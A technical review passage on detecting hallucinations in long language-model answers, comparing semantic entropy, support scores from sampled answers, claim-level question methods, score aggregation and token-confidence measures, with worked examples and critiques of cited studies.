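Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 grouping decisions by hand and found that the entailment model was right 93% of the time on trivia questions and 96% of the time on questions about a passage. But sometimes the right grouping depends on what the question is for.

Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which grouping fails. Asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in two groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer, which naive entropy did not flag. If ten samples split evenly, the score would be 0.69 nats, nearly as high as in the 7-2-1 example, although none of the answers conflict.

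In another of their examples, the method grouped "the industrial sector" with "the heavy industrial sector", which was helpful because the difference didn't matter. But a one-letter difference can matter a great deal, as in their example of a confabulation, where a model sometimes gives the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes as KRAS G12D.

*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), a review that ran semantic entropy on several models, including GPT-5.2, identifies missed matches as a general weakness. Each time the method fails to recognize that two answers mean the same thing, it splits them into separate groups and raises the entropy. This happens especially with short trivia answers, where similar wording is a poor guide to whether two answers share a meaning.

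Some newer methods avoid the strict yes-or-no decision. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) links every pair of answers, with a strength based on the entailment model's estimate of how likely one is to imply the other. It then arranges the answers in a tree of nested groups, so that a year and a full date could share a branch instead of counting as unrelated. Ordinary semantic entropy is the special case with only one level of groups. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) drops the entailment model and compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. This saves the computation of the entailment step, but KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D may well have very similar embeddings. The tests cover only short answers.

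### From a paragraph to a set of questions

Semantic entropy only makes sense if all the samples answer the same question. The obvious way to apply it to a biography, having the model write the next sentence several times from the same preceding text, can break this condition. Farquhar and colleagues point out that one sample may describe the person's family and another their profession. Both sentences may be true, but neither implies the other, so they fall into separate groups. The entropy is then high because the model is unsure about the order of the facts rather than the facts themselves.

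Their solution is to turn each claim back into the answer to a short question:

1. A language model splits the paragraph into claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer, without using the specific facts in it.
3. The original model answers each question three times in as few words as possible. Its prompt includes the user's request and the text so far.
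4. For each question, the count-based formula gives the entropy of the three new answers and the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the score of the claim.

With four items to group, each question has only five possible scores: 0 if all four agree, 0.56 nats for a 3-1 split, 0.69 for 2-2, 1.04 for 2-1-1, and 1.39 if all four differ. Averaging over six questions makes the scale finer, but it can also hide strong disagreement on one question, just as averaging token scores can hide one uncertain token. Suppose the claim "Anna Berg graduated from the academy in 1931" has the wrong year, and only one of the six questions asks about the year. If that question produces four different years and the others produce full agreement, the claim scores 1.39/6, or 0.23. A true claim with one differing answer to each of three questions scores 0.28, so it looks more doubtful than the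 false one.

Farquhar and colleagues identify question writing as the main source of errors. Some questions missed obvious parts of a claim, so they used six questions instead of three. A question that avoids the facts in the claim can also be too open. "What did Berg achieve in the 1930s?" has many true answers, so even a well-informed model would get a high uncertainty score.

They also relaxed the grouping rule for this task. Two answers count as the same if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" would be grouped together. But this rule can also group conflicting dates. If the software compares each answer only with the first member of a group, and that member is "1998", then "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998" can both join the group.

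### The test on 21 biographies

To test the question-based version, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little other coverage. The biographies averaged 442 characters, or roughly 70 words. The researchers checked the 150 claims in them by hand and judged 45 false.

Semantic entropy had a clearly higher AUROC than either asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true or showing GPT-4 the newly sampled answers and then asking whether the original answer was true. The researchers also discarded the most doubtful claims and measured the accuracy of the rest. Semantic entropy was ahead until they had discarded about 20% of the claims, after which showing GPT-4 the sampled answers was slightly better.

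This evidence is encouraging but limited. With 45 false and 105 true claims, an AUROC of 0.75, for example, would have a margin of error of about 0.09. The real uncertainty is larger because claims from the same biography are not independent.

A more serious gap is that the test includes no token scores. GPT-4's interface did not provide token probabilities at the time, so the researchers could not calculate naive entropy. Semantic entropy beat GPT-4's judgement of its own claims, but the test did not show whether it would also beat surprisal or token entropy on the same text.

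The test also can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of grouping. Once each claim has become the answer to a short question, ordinary token scores may work again. *IUQ* (2026), a later question-based method, calculates one of its scores from the token probabilities of short answers about a claim, on the grounds that such scores get weaker as the text gets longer. If this entropy score worked as well as semantic entropy, the questions would account for most of the benefit.

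Bakman and colleagues also adapted existing methods to long answers, for example by generating questions. They found that the adapted methods worked, but less well than on short answers.

### No gain on LongFact

Obeso and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to work without questions. For each entity, they gave the model the text up to that point and sampled ten continuations, each at most twice as long as the entity. They used GPT-4.1 to judge which continuations implied each other, then computed the score with the count-based formula.

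On LongFact, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.714 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.712 for token entropy. For the smaller model, it had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly below token entropy's 0.74. On HealthBench, semantic entropy reached 0.65 for the smaller model and 0.60 for the larger one, no better than token entropy.

Its one clear advantage was with the larger model on LongFact, where its recall was 39% at a 10% false positive rate, compared with 30% for token entropy. In the earlier example of an answer with 18 false entities among 120, that means 7 correct flags instead of 5. With the smaller model, its recall was 27%, slightly lower than token entropy's.

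The adaptation may explain much of this result, because the text before an entity doesn't fully determine what comes next. After "graduated in", for example, both a year and a country may be correct. This is a milder form of the problem that led Farquhar and colleagues to use questions.

The extra length may also cause false alarms. If the entity is "University of Oslo", the samples might include "University of Oslo in 1931" and "University of Oslo, Norway". Neither implies the other, so a strict judge would put them in different groups even though they name the same university.

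Grouping continuations by meaning also can't recover uncertainty that the earlier text has removed. In the example of Berg's academy, nearly all ten continuations would be "Copenhagen", so semantic entropy would be close to zero, just like token entropy.

Asking questions would avoid the changes of topic and most of the trouble with extra words. It wouldn't necessarily avoid the Copenhagen problem, because Farquhar and colleagues also include the text so far in the prompt. If that text names the wrong academy, the model can infer the wrong city from it every time. Neither study tested the other's version, so it isn't clear how much better the question-based method would do on LongFact.

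*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides evidence that earlier errors lower semantic entropy. Chakrabarti used web search to check the claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, then compared the first false claim in each run of consecutive false claims with the later ones. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims. There were 10,900 of these and 2,858 first errors, so the method gave its weaker signal on the larger group. However, the comparison covers only false claims. If semantic entropy also falls on true claims later in an answer, the loss in detection could be smaller than these percentages suggest.

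### Errors that stay the same in every sample

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations and say that it does not cover such consistent errors. They take its success as a sign that confabulations make up a large share of model errors.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that semantic entropy can't detect. They sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. Across four models and two sets of short questions, semantic entropy distinguished these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for all other errors.

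The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, because the researchers selected errors that showed no disagreement. AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little and so score as more uncertain than these errors.

They also counted errors by nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Semantic entropy can therefore miss a growing share of errors as models improve. A second model may help, because different models rarely make the same mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

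Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, try to make models vary the errors they would otherwise repeat across samples. In a first test, Llama-3-8B gave identical answers in all ten samples for about 12% of its errors on one question set. The researchers then trained models on several wordings of each correct answer. A second training stage rewarded lists of varied wordings over lists of near-repeats.

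This training encourages variety in wording, which semantic entropy is supposed to ignore. A model that has learned the fact should vary only its words, while a model that is guessing should also start to vary the fact. The results support this, as semantic entropy rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. At a threshold that left 80% of correct answers unflagged, the share of errors missed fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on questions from Google searches, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on questions based on Wikipedia.

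Both stages together raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.11 over the original models in all nine combinations of model and question set. Ordinary fine-tuning on single answers achieved much of that gain, and the two stages together beat it by only about 0.01 to 0.04. They also reduced accuracy on trivia, for example from 69% to 61% for Llama-3-8B. The second stage alone avoided this loss and still raised that model's AUROC on trivia from 0.78 to 0.82. Questions with several valid answers remained a problem because correct answers still split into different groups. The researchers did not test long answers.

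### Reducing the number of samples

Sampling ten answers to a question takes ten times as much computation as generating one, plus the computation for comparing them. Kuhn and colleagues consider the comparisons a small addition because their entailment model is much smaller than the model that writes the answers.

Unlike token entropy, measuring disagreement between meanings requires extra samples, and longer answers require more of them. The question-based version uses 18 new answers per claim, or 2,160 for an answer with 120 claims. The version by Obeso and colleagues uses 10 short continuations per entity, or 1,200 for 120 entities. Comparing every pair of continuations in both directions then takes 90 judgements per entity, or 10,800 in all.

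Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use a Bayesian method to get more information from each sample. The count-based formula gives two matching answers a score of zero, which implies certainty. The Bayesian method starts with a range of possible distributions over meanings, updates it with each sample, and averages the entropy over the distributions that remain plausible.

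Suppose there are three possible meanings and every distribution over them is equally plausible at first. The expected entropy is 0.78 nats after two matching answers and 0.88 after two different ones, so two samples reveal very little. The method then also uses the model's probabilities. If the matching answers were the same text and the model gave that text a probability of 0.9, its meaning must have a probability of at least 0.9, so the entropy can't be above 0.39 nats.

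The method also keeps sampling on questions where its estimate is still uncertain and stops early on the others. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as the original method to reach the same AUROC. With two samples per question, its AUROC for Llama 2 on trivia was 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the count-based version. With five samples, the scores were closer, at 0.76 and 0.73. It was often competitive even with a single sample, where there is nothing to group and the estimate depends on the probability of one text.

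This use of probabilities should help less with longer texts, because the joint probability of a long text is too small to indicate much about the total probability of its meaning. The method is better suited to the short answers in the question-based version.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) instead steers sampling towards answers with different meanings, so that fewer samples are repeats. Another option is to train a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations, without any sampling. Methods that still sample would have to generate nearly 1,300 extra answers for a text with 120 claims, even if they reduced sampling by as much as Ciosek and colleagues report.

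## Does comparing several full answers work better?

Sampling takes much less compute if all the claims in an answer share the same samples. The model answers the original prompt in full several more times, and software counts how many of the new answers support each claim in the first one. Like the count-based version of semantic entropy, this approach needs only the text of the answers.

### The support score

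SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, splits an answer into sentences and checks each one against other answers to the same prompt. Like semantic entropy, it relies on invented details changing from sample to sample. In *Luq*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed the idea for answers of at least 100 words. They note that methods for short answers usually compare whole responses, but that two long texts on one topic look alike even when their details conflict.

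For a claim $c$ and $N$ further answers $R_1, \dots, R_N$, the simplest support score is the share of answers that imply the claim:

$$S(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[R_k \Rightarrow c].$$

Suppose the first answer about Anna Berg, the invented artist, says that she graduated in 1931. The table shows what five more answers say about her graduation, with invented probabilities from an entailment model.

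| Further answer | Implies the claim | Neutral | Contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She graduated in 1931" | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| "She completed her degree in 1931" | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| "She graduated in 1929" | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Describes only her paintings | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Describes only her family | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Two of the five answers imply the claim, so $S(c)$ is 0.4. Averaging the probabilities in the "implies" column instead gives 0.38.

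### When an answer omits the claim

The main difficulty is that the last two answers don't mention Berg's graduation, but the plain support score counts them the same way as the answer that gives a different year.

Zhang and colleagues drop the neutral class, on the grounds that neutral sentences generally don't affect how factual an answer is. Their method, LUQ, divides the probability of "implies" by the combined probability of "implies" and "contradicts". The example then scores 0.58. The two answers that omit the graduation contribute 0.67 and 0.25, but each figure is a ratio of two tiny probabilities, so the difference between them is mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues say they measure implication instead of contradiction because an irrelevant answer shouldn't count as support. But without the neutral class, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the choice makes no difference.

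Another option is to count every answer that doesn't contradict the claim, which raises the score to 0.81.

A claim's expected score depends on how we count new answers that omit its topic. Let $m$ be the chance that a new answer covers the topic, and $a$ the chance that it then agrees with the claim. The expected score is $ma$ if an omission counts as no support, $1 - m(1-a)$ if it counts as agreement, and $ma + (1-m)/2$ if it counts as half.

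| Claim | $m$ | $a$ | Omission counts 0 | Omission counts ½ | Omission counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact, true | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Minor detail, true | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Guessed graduation year, false | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Invented anecdote, false | 0.1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

If an answer that omits a claim counts as not supporting it, the minor true detail looks more doubtful than the guessed year, even though the answers that mention the detail all agree on it. If the omission counts as agreement, the detail no longer looks doubtful, but the invented anecdote looks as reliable as a well-known fact.

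The half rule puts all four claims in the right order, but only on average over many samples. A topic with $m = 0.1$ has a 59% chance of appearing in none of five further answers. The minor detail and the anecdote would then both score 0.5.

Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AGSC*, found that 40–70% of sentences in long answers were mostly neutral towards the other answers, so how a method treats omissions affects much of the text. For each sentence, their method averages the probabilities of "implies", "contradicts" and "neutral" over the other answers. If "neutral" is the largest, the method uses the gap between "implies" and "contradicts" to decide what to do next. If the gap is above 0.1, a language model splits the sentence into smaller claims, and the method scores those. Otherwise, the method leaves the sentence out as irrelevant.

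In the Berg example, the averages are 0.38 for "implies", 0.42 for "neutral" and 0.19 for "contradicts". The gap between "implies" and "contradicts" is 0.19, so the method would split the sentence.

This rule avoids flagging minor true details that no other answer mentions, but it also fails to flag invented ones for the same reason. It can also discard direct evidence of a conflict, because if one answer supports the claim, another contradicts it equally strongly and the rest omit it, the gap is close to zero and the sentence gets no score. Luo and colleagues warn of a related risk in medical and legal text, where a general-purpose entailment model may mistake a contradiction for a neutral addition.

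### Using the other claims in an answer

Jiang and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to get more information from the same samples. They collect the distinct claims from all the answers and draw a graph that links each claim to every answer that implies it. They then score each claim by its position in the graph. Counting a claim's links gives the support score, but other measures also depend on which answers contain the claim.

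One of these measures is closeness, which is high for a claim that is few steps away from everything else in the graph. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, write it as

$$\frac{N + 2(K-1)}{\sum_{v} \mathrm{dist}(c, v)},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $K$ the number of distinct claims, and the sum runs over all other claims and answers. The numerator is the smallest possible total distance, so the maximum is 1.

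Suppose there are three answers and five claims. The first answer contains claims A, B, D and E, the second contains A, D and E, and the third contains A and C. Claims B and C each appear in only one answer, so both have a support score of 1/3. The distances from B add up to 17 and those from C to 21, which gives closeness scores of 0.65 and 0.52. B scores higher because the other claims in its answer have more support in the other answers.

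This gives a rarely mentioned detail some credit if it appears among well-supported facts, whether the detail is true or false.

### Which design choices matter?

Bouchard and colleagues compared these methods in a framework that separates three choices: whether to score sentences or claims, how to score each one, and how to combine the scores for the whole answer. Their prompts asked for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 other subjects (chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains). They used five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) and sampled ten further answers per prompt. The biographies averaged about 90 words and 23 claims.

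Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each sentence and claim by comparing it with the Wikipedia article. GPT-4o agreed with 89–92% of the claim labels, in a sample with equal numbers of true and false labels, and with 82–85% of the sentence labels. The table gives each method's AUROC range across the five models, using the best version of the method for each model.

| Unit | Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
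|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Compare with each full answer | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Claim | Graph of claims and answers | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Claim | Ask a question about the claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Sentence | Compare with each full answer | 0.65–0.72 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Sentence | Compare with the most similar sentence | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sentence | Ask questions about the sentence | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 |

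Simply checking a claim against each full answer scored within 0.01 of the best method in every combination of model and topic set. Graphs scored slightly higher in most combinations, but they needed about three times as many comparisons, plus extra model calls to split and merge the claims from every sample.

Counting omissions as no support worked best in all ten combinations. On biographies, the average AUROC was 0.77 for the plain probability of "implies", 0.74 for the LUQ ratio and 0.69 for counting answers that don't contradict the claim. On the other topics, the averages were 0.69, 0.67 and 0.64. The most likely explanation is that claims missing from the other answers are false more often than claims that recur. An omission is therefore useful evidence on average, though it is misleading when a true detail is rarely mentioned. Bouchard and colleagues didn't measure how many of the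 false alarms were such details.

The way omissions count may also explain why one method of comparing sentences did poorly. For each sentence, the method searches another answer for the sentence least likely to contradict it. Nearly every answer contains an unrelated sentence that contradicts nothing, so most scores should be close to 1. On the science and geography prompts, the method's AUROC was 0.48 to 0.50.

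For every model, AUROC was 0.05 to 0.12 higher for claims than for sentences. A sentence contained about five claims and counted as false if any of them was wrong, so only 35–53% of the sentences in biographies counted as correct, compared with 65–79% of the claims. Errors are also harder to detect in whole sentences, because a sentence with one wrong year still mostly agrees with the other answers.

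A few samples are enough. For claims, using three further answers instead of one raised AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. With ten samples, checking claims against full answers takes 11 extra model calls, ten to generate the samples and one to split the first answer into claims. This total stays the same however many claims there are. Only the number of comparisons by the much smaller entailment model grows, from 250 for 25 claims to 1,200 for 120.

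### Do questions about each claim help?

Asking a separate question about each claim did worst in this comparison and needed the most calls, about 176 for an answer with 25 claims. Bouchard and colleagues attribute the poor result to how small the claims are. "Katherine Ryan was an actor" is true, but the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" could also produce "comedian" or "writer". A question that allows only one answer, such as "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?", reveals the claim being tested. Using whole sentences partly avoids this problem, because a list of all her professions can be the one correct answer.

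Bakman and colleagues got more encouraging results with questions, but they were comparing different things. They took methods designed for short answers and tried three ways of applying them to a claim:

- score the claim as if it were the answer to the original prompt;
- write a question that the claim answers, and score the claim as the reply;
- have the model answer that question afresh, and score the new reply if it means the same as the claim. If it doesn't, the claim gets the highest possible doubt score.

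The last option generally did best and the first did worst. Writing five questions per claim usually helped, and averaging their scores worked better overall than taking the highest or lowest. Part of the advantage of fresh replies may come from the matching step, which already flags any claim that the model doesn't reproduce. The study used 50 prompts from each of two datasets. It didn't include a method that checks claims against full answers, so its results don't conflict with those of Bouchard and colleagues.

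*IUQ* combines both approaches to deal with false stories that appear in several samples. In one example, a model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a biography to match. Other samples contain nearly the same biography, so the false claims have high support. When the researchers asked about the profession in a separate session, the answers varied.

The method generates up to three questions per claim, which the model answers without seeing the original text. It then estimates how strongly these answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. A contradiction raises the doubt score of that claim and, to a lesser extent, of the ones that follow. This could catch an error like "Copenhagen" in the earlier example, where the model gave the wrong city a probability near 1 because it had already named the wrong academy.

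The study also tests token scores and methods that compare full answers on the same claims. The table shows AUROC averaged over five open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, on biographies and LongFact prompts. Each full-answer method compared five answers.

| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the claim | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.65 | 0.53 |
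| Token entropy of short answers about the claim | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Support score | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Closeness in the graph | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| *IUQ* | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The support score beat the best score from the original answer's tokens by 0.20 on biographies and 0.17 on LongFact. Token entropy was more useful with short answers but still did far worse than counting support. The test covered only 50 people and 50 LongFact topics, and GPT-4o labelled the claims using Wikipedia, so the exact figures could differ in other tests. On LongFact, the token scores were much lower than the 0.71 to 0.76 that Obeso and colleagues reported for entities.

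Adding the questions raised AUROC over the support score by about 0.03 on biographies and 0.02 on LongFact. Passing uncertainty on to later claims contributed less than 0.01, so most of the gain came from the questions. For GPT-4o, the method generated 31,299 short answers for 235 biographies, or about 133 each, and used about 47% more tokens than the graph method.

### From claim scores to a score for the answer

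A system that has to accept or reject a whole answer needs a single number, which most methods get by averaging the claim or sentence scores. LUQ also averages over all the sampled answers, so its score describes the model's uncertainty about the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues compared this score with the share of correct facts in biographies by six models. The Pearson correlation, which would be −1 if factuality fell in exact proportion to uncertainty, ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. The three open models had correlations between −0.72 and −0.78, compared with only −0.17 to −0.29 for a score based on the probability of the whole answer. Choosing the answer from whichever model had the lowest LUQ score improved factuality by up to 5%.

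Like pooled AUROC, these correlations can reflect differences between easy and hard topics. Zhang and colleagues found that models were more accurate and more consistent about people who appear often in Wikipedia.

As with token scores, an average can hide one serious error. An answer with 19 fully supported claims and one unsupported drug dose scores 0.95, higher than an answer whose 20 claims all score 0.9. Averaging also penalises detail. If an answer has ten well-known facts with a support of 0.9 each, adding ten true but rarely mentioned details with a support of 0.1 each lowers its average from 0.9 to 0.5.

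The results of Bouchard and colleagues suggest that this happens in practice. On biographies, averages based on "implies" correlated more strongly with factuality than averages based on "doesn't contradict" for all five models. On science and geography, the order reversed for all five, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.50 for "implies" and 0.34 to 0.58 for "doesn't contradict". But "implies" still ranked the individual claims in the same answers better. The science and geography prompts asked for facts about subjects with very long Wikipedia articles, so accurate answers could easily choose different facts. Bouchard and colleagues offer a different explanation, that averaging may compound the noise in weaker claim scores.

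Scoring an answer by its lowest claim score avoids hiding an unsupported claim, but it reduced the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. One poorly supported claim is weak evidence of how accurate the rest are. Bouchard and colleagues still see a use for the lowest score in high-risk settings, where flagging any doubtful claim matters more than estimating overall accuracy.

Luo and colleagues tried to improve the average by grouping sentences into themes and giving more weight to the dominant ones. On biographies written by GPT-4.1 mini, their full method had a correlation of −0.71 with factuality, compared with −0.57 for a version of LUQ that splits every sentence into claims. It also took about 60% less time, because it split far fewer sentences. On LongFact, the correlation was only −0.37, compared with −0.33 for the LUQ version. With Llama 3 70B, the gains were small or absent on both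 datasets.

Much of the gain on biographies comes from how the method treats omissions. Without that treatment, the correlation weakened to −0.51, and giving every skipped sentence a fixed doubt score of 0.5 only brought it to −0.54.

The contribution of the themes is much less clear. In the published formulas, the weights of each sentence over all themes add up to 1, and a theme's weight is proportional to the total for its sentences. These factors cancel, which leaves the ordinary average:

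$$\sum_k \frac{M_k}{\sum_j M_j}\cdot\frac{1}{M_k}\sum_h \gamma_{hk}\,U(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_h U(h).$$

Here $U(h)$ is the doubt score of sentence or claim $h$, $\gamma_{hk}$ is its weight in theme $k$, $M_k$ is the sum of those weights, and $n$ is the number of scored items. Luo and colleagues nevertheless report that removing the themes weakened the LongFact correlation from −0.37 to −0.20. The formulas can't produce that difference, so either the software doesn't follow them or the comparison changed something besides the themes.

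### Deleting doubtful claims

Claim scores can also be used to edit the answer. Jiang and colleagues proposed deleting every claim that scores below a threshold and having a language model rewrite the answer from the rest. Bouchard and colleagues measured the accuracy of the remaining claims. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on biographies, deleting the lower-scoring half of the claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Accuracy also improved for the other models and topics.

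The gain in accuracy comes with a large loss of true information. At those rates, 72 of every 100 claims are true and 28 are false. Deleting half of them leaves about 45 true claims and 5 false ones, so the deletion removes about 23 false claims and 27 true ones. Because details that few answers mention get low support scores, the edited biography probably keeps the standard facts and loses much of what made the original more informative.

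The graph method can replace some of the lost material, because it also scores claims that appear only in the other samples. But it can't remove an error that most samples share. Luo and colleagues say such scores measure consensus rather than truth.

Deleting claims also hides uncertainty from the reader. Bouchard and colleagues warn that the shorter answer may sound more confident and lead readers to trust the errors that remain. Their software therefore keeps the original answer, the score of every claim, and a record of what it deleted.

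A threshold chosen on one set of topics worked nearly as well on the other. For Llama 4 Maverick, using the other set's threshold for claim scores lowered F1, which combines precision and recall, by at most 0.03. Thresholds transferred less reliably between scoring methods.

### Consistency scores on reasoning

Developers also compare samples of a model's written reasoning. A high AUROC may then show only that the samples reach the same final answer, not that their steps agree. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two edits. One replaced every final answer with the correct one, and the other deleted the lines that announced the answer. Neither edit changed the rest of the reasoning or its original label as correct or incorrect.

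The researchers applied seven existing scores to ten samples per problem, using five models and four sets of problems in science, mathematics, causal reasoning and object tracking. When every sample ended with the correct answer, a version of semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.50 in all 20 combinations of model and problem set, so it apparently detected only disagreement between final answers. When they deleted the answers instead, its AUROC on mathematics rose as high as 0.80.

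Results for RACE, which examines both the reasoning and how well it matches the answer, also changed sharply. For Google's Gemma 3 27B on graduate-level science questions, RACE's AUROC was 0.24 with the corrected answers and 0.59 with the answers removed. Some change is reasonable for RACE, because putting a correct answer after faulty reasoning creates a real mismatch. Other scores were more stable. On mathematics, a score based on contradictions between samples differed by at most 0.02 between the two edits.

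Zollicoffer and colleagues also built a score from surface features of the reasoning, such as questions, hedging words, step lengths and shared vocabulary. This score ignores the lines that announce the answer, so it is stable under these edits largely by design. Its AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.84. Combining it with an existing score raised that score's average AUROC on unedited reasoning by 0.05 to 0.20, depending on the model, so the reasoning contains information that the other scores don't capture.

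The tests only work on problems with one correct final answer. A biography has no such answer to replace, and Zollicoffer and colleagues say open-ended text would require different edits.

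## When does confidence track truth?

How well confidence indicates truth depends on the question, the model's training and the kind of error. The same score can be useful for one model and worthless for another. In a comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, the length-normalised probability of a whole biography correlated with its share of true claims at 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but at only 0.03 for each of the two Gemini models.

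### When the first word settles the answer

Token probabilities work best when the answer is a single name. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use the next-token distribution at just one position, the first token of the answer itself, after skipping punctuation and lead-ins such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most probable tokens, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and define first-token confidence as

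$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the rescaled distribution. The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if 100 tokens share it equally. Two equally likely tokens give 0.85, and four give 0.70.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. For comparison, they sampled ten more answers to each question and measured how many agreed with the original. They also asked each model to rate its own answer from 0 to 100. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three models.

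| Score | Answers generated | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| Agreement in the first word | 11 | 0.802 | 0.703 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 |

First-token confidence had a statistically significant lead over agreement in meaning in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that it matches agreement. Combining the two scores raised AUROC by only 0.02 on average. For these questions, the ten extra answers mostly repeat information already in the first-token distribution. Agreement in the first word probably does worse than first-token confidence because ten samples give only a rough estimate of that distribution, which the software can read directly.

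The chain rule for entropy explains why one position can be enough. If $Y_1$ is the first token of the answer and $Y_{>1}$ is the rest, then

$$H(Y) = H(Y_1) + H(Y_{>1} \mid Y_1).$$

Suppose a model is guessing evenly among Oslo, Bergen, Copenhagen and Stockholm as the birthplace of Anna Berg, the invented artist from earlier sections. If the four names begin with different tokens, all 2 bits of entropy are in the first token and the second term is zero. If the candidates began with the same token, as "John Adams" and "John Quincy Adams" do, the score would leave out some of the uncertainty.

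The first token of a biography is probably "Anna", and the probability distribution over that token contains almost no information about where she studied. A detector could instead measure entropy at the first token of every name and date. But entropy at those positions also reflects choices of topic and wording, which a trivia question mostly rules out. The earlier text may also have made a false name nearly certain to come next.

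Gabriel and Wang warn that their result may not carry over to long answers, larger models or answers based on retrieved documents, and that the score doesn't reliably find false answers with high probability. They also did not test the probability of the whole answer, so the study doesn't show that the first token is better than all the tokens together.

### Why a model trained on tokens can be calibrated over meanings

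Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that the confidence of base models in a meaning usually matches their accuracy. Base models have had no training after pretraining, and there is no obvious reason to expect this match, because pretraining only trains a model to predict tokens. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 name Paris in some form, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 0.7. The model is calibrated over meanings if about 70% of its answers with this confidence are right.

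Like the argument by Kalai and colleagues in the first section, their explanation starts from what a calibration error would cost in training. Suppose a model has a confidence of $c$ in its most likely meaning on some set of questions, but that meaning is right only a fraction $a$ of the time. One could multiply the probability of every text with that meaning by $e^\tau$ and rescale the total to 1. The average loss then changes by

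$$\Delta L(\tau) = \log(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau.$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope of the loss is $c - a$, so a small adjustment lowers the loss unless confidence already equals accuracy. With a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.6, the best adjustment lowers the loss by about 0.023 nats per answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

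The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. The researchers assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. The adjustment is not obviously easy, because the model writes one token at a time. To make the answer "Paris" less likely, it has to change the probability of the answer's first token, which might be "The", and "The" could begin "The capital is Paris" or "The capital is Lyon". The model therefore needs to estimate, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up with each meaning. It only has to predict its own answer, not the correct one. The researchers prove that if the model has such estimates at every step, a small extra calculation is enough to make the adjustment.

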